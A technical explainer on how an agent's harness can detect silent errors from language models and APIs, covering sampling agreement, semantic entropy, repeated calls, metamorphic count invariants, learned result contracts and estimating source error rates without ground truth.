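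For detecting errors, the size of the majority matters more than the majority answer. On GSM8K, answers that a larger share of the samples agreed on were more often right, so a small majority can indicate a possible error. The model's own probabilities were less useful because it rated its different attempts as about equally likely.

Repeating a call works if correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. The samples must also vary. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. Many other learned tools have no randomness. An object detector will usually give the same photograph the same label on every call, and only changing the photograph could produce a different one.

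Agreement on the final answer doesn't verify the steps that led to it. PaLM-540B correctly answered no in two samples when asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of the samples gave inaccurate populations for both cities. An agent that copied those figures into a report would repeat the error, because the vote compared only the final answers.

### Showing the model its own samples

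A harness can also ask the model to judge the answers instead of counting them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models of up to 52 billion parameters whether their own answers to questions were true or false. They used the probability that a model assigned to "true" as its confidence score.

The score became more accurate when the prompt also listed five of the model's answers as brainstormed ideas. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The list helped considerably with short answers, but less with code and worked solutions to maths problems.

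Without solved examples in the prompt, the method's scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't expose. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, so the method may get harder to apply as the tool improves.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers. When they are sentences, the harness has to count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other given the question, and they use another language model to check this.

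They then measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

*H = −Σ p log p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum covers all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The researchers also have a version that weights each answer by its token probability, but this simpler one needs only the text and performed about as well.

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
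|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

A threshold of 0.4 would ignore a single stray answer and flag the other three divided sets. But entropy can be higher even when the leading answer has more support, as in the 7/2/1 split compared with the 5/5 split. Entropy also describes the whole set rather than the one answer the agent is about to use. If that answer is the odd one out in a 9/1 split, the entropy is low even though the answer is probably wrong. The harness should therefore also check that the agent's answer belongs to the largest group.

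Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. They took one answer at a low temperature as the model's best attempt, then sampled ten more at a higher temperature to compute the entropy. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 79% of the time, an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.69. Kadavath and colleagues' method scored 0.70, but that method improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

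An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but far from decisive. If the scores of correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of correct answers would catch only about 44% of wrong ones. Real scores won't fit those curves exactly, so a builder has to measure the false alarm and detection rates on their own tool.

Some false alarms come from the grouping. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping treated these as different answers, which made a correct response look uncertain. For a tool that returns dates or amounts, code that compares them at the precision the task needs may group them better than a language model does.

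Long answers need an extra step, because two correct biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Checking one paragraph can therefore take dozens of calls.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such inconsistency to models answering questions without the necessary knowledge.

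If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such systematic errors. Their score of 0.79 includes these errors, since they counted wrong answers of every kind.

Errors that recur when a call is repeated may be common. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that different language models often chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. If separately trained models make the same mistakes, one model will presumably repeat its own at least as often.

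Errors in the model's input can also make repeated calls agree on a wrong answer. If a search tool summarises an outdated page, ten summaries will probably all repeat the outdated information, because resampling only changes how the model summarises the page. To test the retrieval step, the harness would have to repeat the search as well, and even that may return the same page.

### Resending a request to an API

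For a conventional API, the chance of exposing a fault depends on how often it returns the same wrong value. Suppose a call has just returned a wrong result, and each repeat has probability *r* of returning that same result. If the harness makes *k* calls in total, the chance that at least one repeat differs from the first is

*P = 1 − r^(k−1)*.

| Chance of the same wrong value (*r*) | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
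|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 51% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a persistent fault, such as an ignored filter, which no number of repeats will reveal.

An average value of *r* can be misleading. Suppose half of an API's faults are transient, with *r* = 0.3, and half are persistent, with *r* = 1. Ten calls would expose nearly all of the transient faults and none of the persistent ones, or about 50% of the total. Putting the average *r* of 0.65 into the formula gives 98%. If extra calls stop finding new faults, the ones that remain are probably persistent.

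The formula also assumes that the repeats are independent. If a server is overloaded for a minute, three calls within a second may all return the same truncated list. Spacing the calls further apart makes them more independent, but the true value may change between them.

### Faults that recur on every call

Dip and colleagues tested repeated calls on AgentOrchBench, a benchmark they built to measure silent failures. In each of its 36 tasks, an agent must count how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions, such as being a tumour sample and having passed quality control. The agent works from a command line and can call eight services, which the researchers reset before each task. The records are synthetic, so the agent cannot know the answer from training. It also cannot inspect the matching records, because the catalogue returns only a count.

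The researchers introduced six faults into the catalogue server, one at a time. The server

- dropped the last condition
- reported at most five matches
- joined conditions with OR when the request said AND
- ignored conditions on a certain field
- ignored the word NOT
- added one to the count.

Each fault returned HTTP 200 and recurred on every call. The researchers scored each answer as correct, wrong or unknown by comparing it with the count from the original data.

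One experiment tested two ways of repeating calls with seven open-weight models. In **blind retry**, the harness sends every request twice and shows the agent only the second response. In **re-query**, it shows the agent both responses.

| Method | Wrong answers with a fault |
|---|---|
| No repeat | 74.0% |
| Blind retry | 74.4% |
| Re-query | 74.9% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between models. Nor could repetition have helped, because the researchers designed every fault to recur, which makes *r* equal to 1. (Without the NOT fault, which rarely affected the requested counts, the share of wrong answers would have been higher.)

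The team also added blind retry to their test of nine public APIs, in which the documentation gave a wrong filter name. Agents still reported a wrong count in 89.5% of runs, compared with 89.8% without retries. This shows that one realistic kind of silent fault survives a retry in live services, but not how often real faults persist, because the researchers had chosen filter names that they knew these APIs ignored.

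### Faults that clear

Blind retry did much better on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks. The researchers compared blind retry with a baseline agent with no repeated calls and with their own system, SilentGuard, which repeats a call only if the first result fails a check. For ToolMaze, SilentGuard learned its checks from correct responses. In all three set-ups, the agent received a warning when a result looked suspicious.

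| Duration of fault | No repeat | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| First two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

Each figure is the share of tasks that the agents completed. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, blind retry completed more tasks than SilentGuard on the short faults, probably because it doesn't have to detect anything. It discards the first response whether or not it looks wrong, while SilentGuard passes on a plausible wrong value that breaks none of its learned checks.

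When the fault lasted two calls, blind retry helped even though the second response was still wrong, probably because it used up both faulty calls at once and any later call to the tool returned a correct result. This advantage depends on the fault clearing after a set number of calls. An overloaded server recovers with time, and more requests may even delay its recovery.

These tests also favoured blind retry by always putting the fault in the first call. If each call instead had an independent 5% chance of returning a wrong result, replacing the first response with the second would not reduce the error rate. Comparing the two would be much more useful, because the harness could flag the 9.5% of pairs in which exactly one response is wrong, although it could not tell which one. Both responses would be wrong in only 0.25% of pairs.

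Blind retry produces two results but discards one without comparing them, so it isn't really a detector. Zhang and colleagues' filter compared the two results and let no corrupted ones through.

Agents are unlikely to make this comparison on their own. In Kraishan's study, they often called a tool again after a silent fault but nearly always changed the arguments. Changing the arguments may be a good way to test the tool, but a different answer could then be correct. The harness should therefore repeat the call with the same arguments.

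### Repeats that differ for harmless reasons

Correct results can also change between two calls. Li and colleagues found that live totals drift, so a harness that requires an exact match will raise false alarms.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If live updates change the total in 2% of repeated calls, and a transient fault affects one call in 1,000, there will be about 20 false alarms for every real one. The builder can measure how much correct results normally differ between calls and set the tolerance just above that. The check will then miss smaller errors, such as a count that is off by one.

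A third call sometimes makes it possible to tell a failed call from a change in the data. If three calls return 3,216, then 1,608, then 3,216 records, the second one probably failed, since live data would rarely halve and then go back to exactly the same total. If they return 3,216, 3,217 and 3,217, someone has probably added a record.

Repeated calls may also return the same records in a different order, because many databases do not guarantee the order of equally ranked records. If order doesn't matter to the task, the harness should compare the lists as sets. The first page of a longer list may still differ, because a tie at the cut-off can put a different record on the page in each call. Sorting by a unique identifier avoids this if the API supports it. The harness should also ignore fields that are supposed to change, such as a request number or timestamp.

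Some tools that look like conventional APIs contain learned models. A search engine may use one to rank its results, and may also give different users different versions of the ranking. The builder should send some ordinary queries several times before choosing a rule for comparing repeated calls, because they can't tell from the tool's name how much its results vary.

### Repeats that add no evidence

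A cache can make a transient fault look persistent. Suppose an overloaded database returns half a list, and a cache stores that response for ten minutes. During that time, every identical request will get the same half list from the cache, even if the database recovers within a second.

The cache may belong to the API, a network service in between, or the harness itself. The harness's cache is the easiest to overlook, because builders often add one to save money on repeated calls. The check needs to bypass it. Some APIs also let a client request a fresh result. If the response includes the time the server computed it, two identical times mean the second response is probably a copy of the first.

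Adding a meaningless parameter to make the request look new is riskier. An API that ignores unknown parameters may return a fresh result, but one that validates its input will reject the request.

### When it is safe to repeat a call

Repeating a call can do harm if the call does more than return information. Paying an invoice twice, for example, is worse than most of the errors that a retry could catch. On ToolMaze, blind retry repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard.

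A call is usually safe to repeat if it only reads data. A call that changes something is safe to repeat if making it twice has the same effect as making it once, a property known as idempotence. Setting a delivery address to 12 High Street is idempotent, but adding an item to a basket is not.

Some payment services accept a unique key with each request. If a second request has the same key, the service does not charge the customer again, so retrying is safe. However, the service typically returns its stored response to the first request, so the retry adds no evidence that the response was right. After a payment, looking up the payment record gives the harness more information than a retry.

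One compromise is to repeat every read but not bookings, payments or messages. Dip and colleagues did not test this, but it should keep much of blind retry's benefit on short faults without the duplicate actions. The builder has to label each tool by what it does, because a tool's name may not reveal a side effect. For example, opening a message may mark it as read, and a one-time download link may stop working after the first request.

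Cost and API usage limits also restrict how often a call can be repeated. Ten samples from a paid model cost about ten times as much as one. Two or three calls are enough to detect many transient API faults, as long as the harness spaces them out. If the results still agree, the remaining concern is a persistent fault, which more identical calls won't detect.

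## Asking the same tool a related question

If an API ignores a misnamed filter, repeating the request will return the same wrong count every time. The harness can still detect the error by changing the request in a way that has a known effect on the correct result.

Suppose the broken calculator from the second section returns 213 for 9 × (20 + 7). The harness can also ask it for 9 × 20 and 9 × 7, which must add up to the first answer. If the calculator returns 180 and 63, at least one of the three results is wrong, because 180 + 63 is 243, not 213.

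A relation like this, which holds whenever the tool works correctly, is an invariant. It can also hold when every result is wrong. If the calculator flips the sign of every answer, it returns −243, −180 and −63, and −180 + (−63) still equals −243.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check directly. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It's easy to check that the path exists, but checking that no shorter one exists means solving the problem again.

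A tester can check a program that finds distances in a network by asking it related questions. The distance from *y* to *x* should equal the distance from *x* to *y*. If the path from *x* to *y* passes through *v*, the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* should add up to the total. In a small network, a faulty program gives 34 as the distance from *c* to *a*, and these questions reveal the fault.

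The relation between the answers has to hold whenever the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues point out that reversing the path doesn't work for networks whose links have a direction. Using this check on a driving-distance tool would therefore cause false alarms wherever there are one-way streets. Splitting the route at a point along the way works whether or not the links have a direction.

In another of their examples, a program reports that an entry is missing from a large database, so the tester searches for an entry that is certainly there. Similarly, when the people-search API from the first section finds no one under `vice_president`, an agent's harness could repeat the search for a large company that certainly has vice presidents. A second empty result would suggest that the API doesn't recognise the term.

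The method also works on live systems, provided that the follow-up requests, like repeated calls, do not modify production data.

### Splitting a set into parts

Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su applied the idea to databases in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020). A condition in a database query can be true for a row, false, or unknown because the row lacks a necessary value. They queried the database for the rows in each group, combined the results and compared them with the rows from a query that has no condition. If the two sets differ, the database has a bug.

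According to the software-research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), the method found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, and developers fixed 125 of them. Of the 175, 77 were logic bugs, which make a database return wrong results, and the rest caused errors or crashes.

The method also avoids the problem of two tools interpreting the same query differently. Rigger's slides quote Cockroach Labs, which makes the CockroachDB database, explaining that it could not check its results against the Postgres database because the two interpret some queries slightly differently. A single database's answers to related questions all follow the same definitions.

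Dip and colleagues use a two-way version of this split to check counts while an agent is working. Their system, SilentGuard, tests whether

*N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)*,

where *N* is the count that the API returns. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 samples. Of these, 240 are tumour samples, and 90 of the tumour samples passed quality control. Another 70 samples passed but are not tumours. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed, and the harness sends the other two queries itself.

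| Fault | Tumour, passed | Tumour, not passed | Tumour | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 150 | 240 | No |
| Ignores the quality condition | 240 | 240 | 240 | Yes |
| Reports at most five matches | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Joins conditions with OR | 310 | 330 | 240 | Yes |
| Adds one to every count | 91 | 151 | 241 | Yes |
| Ignores the word NOT | 90 | 90 | 240 | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm, because the count that the agent asked for is correct.

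### How many conditions to check

The harness has to run this test on every condition. Suppose the API ignores the tumour condition instead of the quality one. The agent's query then returns 160, the number of samples that passed, whether or not they are tumours. If the harness tests only the quality condition, it gets 240 samples when it negates the condition and 400 when it leaves it out. Since 160 + 240 = 400, the test misses the fault. If the harness negates the tumour condition or leaves it out, the API still returns 160 each time, and the test detects the fault because 160 + 160 does not equal 160.

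Each condition needs two extra queries, so a request with three conditions needs six. Dip and colleagues tested whether a harness needs all of them, using the 36 tasks in AgentOrchBench and the six faults described in the previous section.

| Conditions checked | Extra queries, no fault | Extra queries, fault | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.0% |
| One at random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.4% |
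| Two at random | 4.0 | 4.0 | 94.4% |
| All, stopping at the first failure | 5.2 | 2.3 | 97.2% |
| All | 5.2 | 5.2 | 97.2% |

None of these versions raised a false alarm on a fault-free result. The full check missed only cases in which the API ignored a field but the count stayed the same. The check therefore works on the faults its designers anticipated, but an unfamiliar API would be a much harder test.

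The averages also make the versions with fewer checks look better than they are. When the API ignored conditions on one field, checking one random condition caught the fault in 33.3% of tasks, compared with 83.3% for the full check. Dip and colleagues found ignored filters more often than any other fault in real APIs, so the additional checks are probably worthwhile. Stopping at the first failure saves few checks in ordinary use, because most results are correct and the harness has to check every condition when a result is correct.

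### Changing a filter's value

A less demanding check is to change one filter's value and see whether the result changes. If an agent requests samples that passed quality control, the harness also requests samples that failed. An API that ignores the filter returns the same count both times. This value-swap check takes one extra query per filter and does not require the API to support NOT.

Dip and colleagues probed public APIs and found 28 misnamed filters that the APIs silently ignored. The value-swap check caught 26 of them. The two misses were on Zenodo and DataCite, which both host research data.

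The check detects only whether a filter has some effect, so it misses a filter that the API applies incorrectly. In the catalogue example, an API that joins conditions with OR would return different counts for passed and failed samples, and the check would accept both. The check can also raise a false alarm if two values happen to have the same count. Comparing the first few records as well as the totals, as Li and colleagues did in their probe, makes false alarms less likely.

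Small changes in live data cause the opposite problem. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with the wrong date format for iNaturalist, which silently ignores dates in that format. Even though the harness used the value-swap check, seven of the agents' 35 answers were wrong. In four of those seven, the total had changed slightly between the two queries, so the ignored filter appeared to have an effect. The harness should therefore treat a filter as working only if the total changes by more than its normal drift.

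### Checking the request against published parameters

If an API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can reject any request that uses a parameter not on the list. This check needs no extra queries and stops the error before the API returns anything.

Dip and colleagues compared the two checks on nine public APIs, using documentation in which one filter name was slightly wrong. With both checks, the harness withheld or rejected whatever failed.

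| Check | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Value swap | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Published parameters | 21.0% | 70.8% |

Both checks prevented most of the wrong answers, but the parameter check led to far more correct answers. This is probably because its error message lists the allowed parameters, so the agent can often find the right name and try again.

The parameter check cannot detect a bad value under a valid name. When it was the only check, a wrong date format on iNaturalist still made every answer wrong. It also cannot inspect filters written inside a longer text query. In NCBI's gene database, for example, `human[orgn]` goes inside the search term, and the list of parameters doesn't cover that syntax.

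The other two checks can cover some of these gaps. Dip and colleagues sent five queries with misspelt filter values to each of the three public APIs that silently ignored such errors. The count identity caught all ten on Europe PMC and GitHub, where the value is part of a text query, and the value swap caught all five on iNaturalist. Neither check raised a false alarm on correctly spelt values. The test was small, but it used real faults in live services.

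### Invariants for lists, pages and updates

Many tools return records instead of counts, and their results have invariants too. Dip and colleagues suggest several:

- In a filtered list, every record meets the filter, no record appears twice, and the length matches the reported total.
- Two pages of the same results have no records in common.
- Results sorted by date are in date order, and results for a date range fall within it.
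- After an update, reading the record returns the new value.

They tested only the first of these. It can expose a record that does not belong in the list, but not one that the API left out, because it checks only the returned records, one by one.

Dip and colleagues also read the documentation of 13 public APIs to see how widely invariant checks like these apply. Of 84 operations, 61 allowed at least one, including all 43 that search or list records but only 5 of the 16 that fetch a single record by its identifier. The share is probably lower for other APIs, because these 13 are well documented.

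Writing invariants for each API by hand takes time. Li and colleagues credit the idea behind their probe to earlier research by Segura and colleagues, who identified 20 relations for Spotify and 40 for YouTube by hand. Segura and colleagues also grouped relations into six general patterns, such as one result being a subset of another or two results having nothing in common. A builder can apply some of these patterns automatically. For example, adding any filter to a search should return a subset of the original results. Li and colleagues similarly generated their test calls from the published schemas, so they could probe many endpoints without writing rules for each.

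Using more than one kind of invariant helps because each misses different faults. In the calculator example, checking sums cannot detect that every sign is wrong, but checking products can. The calculator would return −9 for 9 × 1, −27 for 27 × 1 and −243 for 9 × 27, but the product of −9 and −27 is 243, not −243.

Database testing shows how large these differences can be. In *Keep It Simple*, Ba and Rigger (2024) tested databases by comparing the results of different query plans, the internal steps a database can use to answer a query. Two earlier methods, one of them query partitioning, could not find 81% of the logic bugs that this method found, while this method missed 86% of the bugs that the earlier two had found.

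### Wrong answers that still add up

Some faults affect all the related results consistently, like the word-stem matching in the first section, so the invariant still holds. Suppose the catalogue matches the beginning of a value instead of the whole value, so a search for `pass` also finds 20 tumour samples marked `pass-provisional`. The catalogue returns 110 samples that passed and 130 that did not. These add up to 240, so the count identity holds even though only 90 samples passed.

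Dip and colleagues also built an API to defeat the check. It inflates every filtered count and adjusts its answers to the follow-up queries so that they still add up. Checking every condition caught only 2.8% of its wrong counts, and choosing conditions at random did no better.

An API can have this effect without being malicious. If someone mislabels 30 failed tumour samples as passed when loading the data, the catalogue will count the labels correctly and report that 120 samples passed and 120 did not. Both numbers are wrong, and only a source with different data could reveal the error.

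The agent can also ask the tool a different question from the user's. Dip and colleagues replayed the final query behind 60 of the wrong answers that agents had given on six public APIs despite SilentGuard's protection, to see whether the count identity would have caught them.

| Result of the replay | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The identity failed, so the check would have caught the error | 8 |
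| The query had only one condition left, because the agent had dropped the other | 14 |
| The identity held | 38 |

In the last group, the agent wrote a query that was consistent but did not match the task. For example, it searched for a word anywhere in a record when it should have searched a particular field. The API returned the correct results for that query, so no comparison of its results could reveal the mistake.

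Catching 8 of 60 errors is a poor rate, but these errors had already got past SilentGuard's other checks on those APIs, so they were unusually hard to catch. Once the harness blocks the obvious faults, many of the remaining errors may be in how the agent translates the user's request into a query. The harness would have to compare the query with the request to catch those.

### When a correct result breaks the rule

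The count identity also depends on assumptions about the API, and it raises false alarms when they are wrong.

Missing values are probably the most common problem. Suppose 90 of the 240 tumour samples passed, 130 failed and 20 have no recorded status. Many databases omit the last group from a query for samples that did not pass, so the harness gets 90 + 130 = 220 instead of 240 and flags a correct count as an error. Rigger and Su's three-way split, which SilentGuard does not use, avoids this by counting the 20 separately, but it needs another query per condition.

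**Unsupported negation** has a similar effect. If the API ignores NOT, the harness gets 90 + 90 = 180 instead of the expected 240, as in the last row of the fault table. If the field has a short list of possible values, the builder can avoid NOT by adding up the counts for all of them. This works only if each record has exactly one value. A sample tagged with two tissue types, for example, would be counted twice.

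**Changing or estimated totals** can also cause a mismatch between the parts and the whole. If someone adds a tumour sample between the queries, the parts may add up to 240 while the total is 241. As with repeated calls, the harness can rerun the check or allow for normal drift.

These problems were rare in the live tests. When Dip and colleagues replayed 49 correct answers to queries with two or more conditions, the identity raised no false alarms. A sample of that size is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. A builder should test the identity on ordinary queries to each API, especially ones that involve incomplete fields, before treating a failure as proof of an error.

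### Learning rules from past results

Many tools have no exact invariant that a builder can write in advance. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that infers likely rules, called contracts, from a tool's past results. It examines calls made while the tool was working correctly and looks for patterns that held every time. When a new result breaks a contract, the monitor raises an alarm.

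| Type of rule | What the program needs to see in clean results | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | The same fields in every result, with consistent types | A temperature arrives as text |
| Echo | A result repeats a value from the request in at least two calls | The flight number differs from the one requested |
| Positive value | A number is above zero in at least three results | A price is negative |
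| Category | A field such as currency has at most eight values across at least four results | The currency is one the program has never seen |
| Linear relation | Two numbers fit the same straight-line formula in at least four results | A cart's subtotal does not fit its number of items |
| Date order | One date is never later than another in at least two results | An end date comes before its start date |

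The program rejects any rule with even one exception in the clean results. It needs no language model and took less than two seconds to learn 15,041 rules from 400 ToolMaze workflows. Checking a result against these rules takes no extra tool calls, unlike checking the count identity.

Some of these rules rest on very little evidence. A cart's subtotal is proportional to its number of items only if every item costs the same, so that rule may reflect a coincidence in the clean runs. Dip and colleagues estimate the chance that a learned rule will fail on a correct result as

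*1 / (n + 2)*,

where *n* is the number of clean examples in which it held. That gives 25% for a date rule based on two examples. A rule needs 98 examples to bring the estimate down to 1%, and the best-supported rule in their own ToolMaze runs had 52.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the rules on ToolMaze workflows that the program had not learned from. They compared the rules with two earlier versions of their detector, one of which checked only the published structure of the results.

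| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published structure only | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| Learned rules, early version | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Learned rules, final test | 79.6% | 1.39% |

The early version's figures come from simpler workflows, so the last two rows do not show how much the rules improved. The difference between the first and last rows still matters in practice. If one result in 100 is faulty, about 37% of the alarms from the learned rules would be real, compared with 3% for the structure check.

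These rates are per result, and a long task gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. In a separate test with no faults, it raised at least one false alarm in 14 of 114 runs.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the program on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 real public tools. It learned rules from some of each tool's responses, checked others, and flagged 0.80% of those it checked. Nobody verified every alarm, but the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.80%, because that figure counts all alarms, both correct and false. The hit rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the responses were wrong.

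The hit rate depends heavily on whether a fault changes something the rules describe. It fell to about 46% on faults modelled on real incidents. On the wrong counts in AgentOrchBench, Dip and colleagues found that learned rules raised an alarm in only 3.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of runs without one. If the catalogue returns 240 instead of 90, the result still has the right fields and a positive whole number, so it breaks none of the rules. The count identity detects that fault easily, but it cannot detect a negative price or the wrong flight number.

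Learned rules also go out of date. If a shop starts accepting a new currency, the monitor will flag correct results until the builder runs the learning program again. Relearning can also build a fault into the rules if the fault is already in the "clean" results. If an API had always returned prices in cents under a field named `price_usd`, its results would satisfy every learned rule, and the monitor might raise an alarm only when someone fixed the fault.

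## Finding which source is wrong and combining the cues

When two results conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. If one database lists 14 papers and another lists 19, the first may be missing five or the second may include five that don't belong. The agent needs to know which error occurred before it can choose a remedy.

An invariant has the same problem within a single tool, because it compares the answers to several queries and any of them could be wrong. Dip and colleagues tested their count identity on six kinds of fault written after they had finalized the system's design. It flagged 79 of 132 wrong counts, but also 43 of 84 correct ones. In those 43 cases, the API had answered the agent's query correctly but the harness's follow-up queries wrongly, so the check had detected a real API fault even though the agent's count was correct.

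The tools' past error rates give a first guess at which one is wrong. In the earlier example, where tool A is wrong 5% of the time and tool B 8%, B alone is wrong in about 60% of the disagreements. That favours A, but it's far too weak to determine which tool is wrong in any single case.

### Adding a third source

Suppose three tools report whether a product is in stock. Tool A is wrong 5% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. Their errors are independent, and the agent takes the majority answer.

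| Vote | Share of calls | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| A and B against C | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| A and C against B | 8.5% | 89.4% |
| B and C against A | 5.5% | 65.5% |

Overall, the majority is wrong 3.3% of the time, less often than A alone. But when B and C outvote A, they are wrong about a third of the time, so the harness should treat that vote as an unresolved conflict.

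A majority is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because independent errors rarely match. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, then when B and C agree against A, they are right about 95% of the time. But all three tools may then give different answers, leaving no majority.

The third tool may make the result worse if its errors are not independent of the other tools' errors. Suppose B and C read the same stock feed, and mistakes in the feed cause half of B's errors and a quarter of C's. Each tool is as accurate as before, but the majority vote is now wrong 6.7% of the time, so the agent would do better to use A alone.

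A **weighted vote** lets more reliable tools count for more. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for a tool with error rate *e* is

*w = ln((1 − e) / e)*,

provided that both answers are equally likely beforehand. This gives A a weight of 2.94, B 2.20 and C 1.39. B and C together still outweigh A, so the result is the same as a plain majority. If A were wrong only 2% of the time, its weight would be 3.89 and it would win every vote. A plain majority would then be wrong 2.5% of the time, slightly worse than A alone. Weights do not solve the problem of the stock feed, because they still count its mistakes twice.

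The agent can also check with a **slower trusted source**, such as a shop assistant who looks at the shelf. It can save time by doing this only when the fast tools disagree, which happens on about one call in eight for the pair with error rates of 5% and 8%. But it will then miss every case in which both tools give the same wrong answer.

Trusted sources make mistakes too. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If the shop assistant is wrong 2% of the time, a tool with a true error rate of 5% will appear to be wrong 6.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 3% of the time when the tool repeats all of the assistant's mistakes.

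### Estimating error rates without right answers

Setting the weights requires each source's error rate, but a builder may have no correct answers to measure it against. Medical researchers have the same problem when a definitive diagnosis is risky or expensive. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for comparing three observers instead of two.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show why three is enough under certain assumptions. Two yes-or-no tools agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of calls on which they agree is

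*a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂*,

which rearranges to

*(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1*.

The agreement rate between two tools gives one equation with two unknown error rates, so it cannot determine either. With three tools, there are three pairwise agreement rates, which give three equations for the three error rates. Suppose that in the stock tools' log, A and B agree on 86% of calls, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%.

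1. Double each agreement rate and subtract 1. This gives 0.72 for A and B, 0.54 for A and C, and 0.48 for B and C.
2. Multiply the two numbers that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. This equals (1 − 2e)² for tool A.
3. Take the square root, 0.9. A's error rate is therefore 5%.
4. Divide 0.72 by 0.9 to get 0.8, which gives B an error rate of 10%. Divide 0.54 by 0.9 to get 0.6, which gives C 20%.

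The calculation assumes that each tool is right more often than wrong, because error rates of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce the same agreement. It also needs plenty of data. With 1,000 calls, the estimate of A's error rate would usually fall between about 3% and 7%. With 100, it could be from zero to about 12%.

A less obvious assumption is that a tool errs equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. If all three tools often miss products that are in stock but rarely invent stock, their errors will cluster on the same products and won't be independent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more flexible method for patient records, which also handles questions with more than two answers. It works by repeated guessing:

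1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each source errs for each true answer, as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

This method still assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is known. Differences in difficulty are enough to break that assumption. For example, if half the questions are hard, and two tools are each wrong on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, each tool is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent within each difficulty level, both are wrong on 1.64% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a difficulty term for each question to try to correct for this.

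### When shared errors distort the estimates

Common-cause errors do more damage, because they make the affected tools look reliable. With the faulty stock feed, B and C agree on 82% of calls instead of 74%, and the three-tool calculation goes wrong:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Estimate with independent errors | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Estimate with the shared stock feed | 11% | 4% | 16% |

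B now appears to be the best tool, so a weighted vote would give it the most weight. If C copied B, the calculation would give both an error rate of zero and A an error rate of 14%. The agreement rates do not reveal the mistake. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied how dependent errors affect similar estimates for medical tests.

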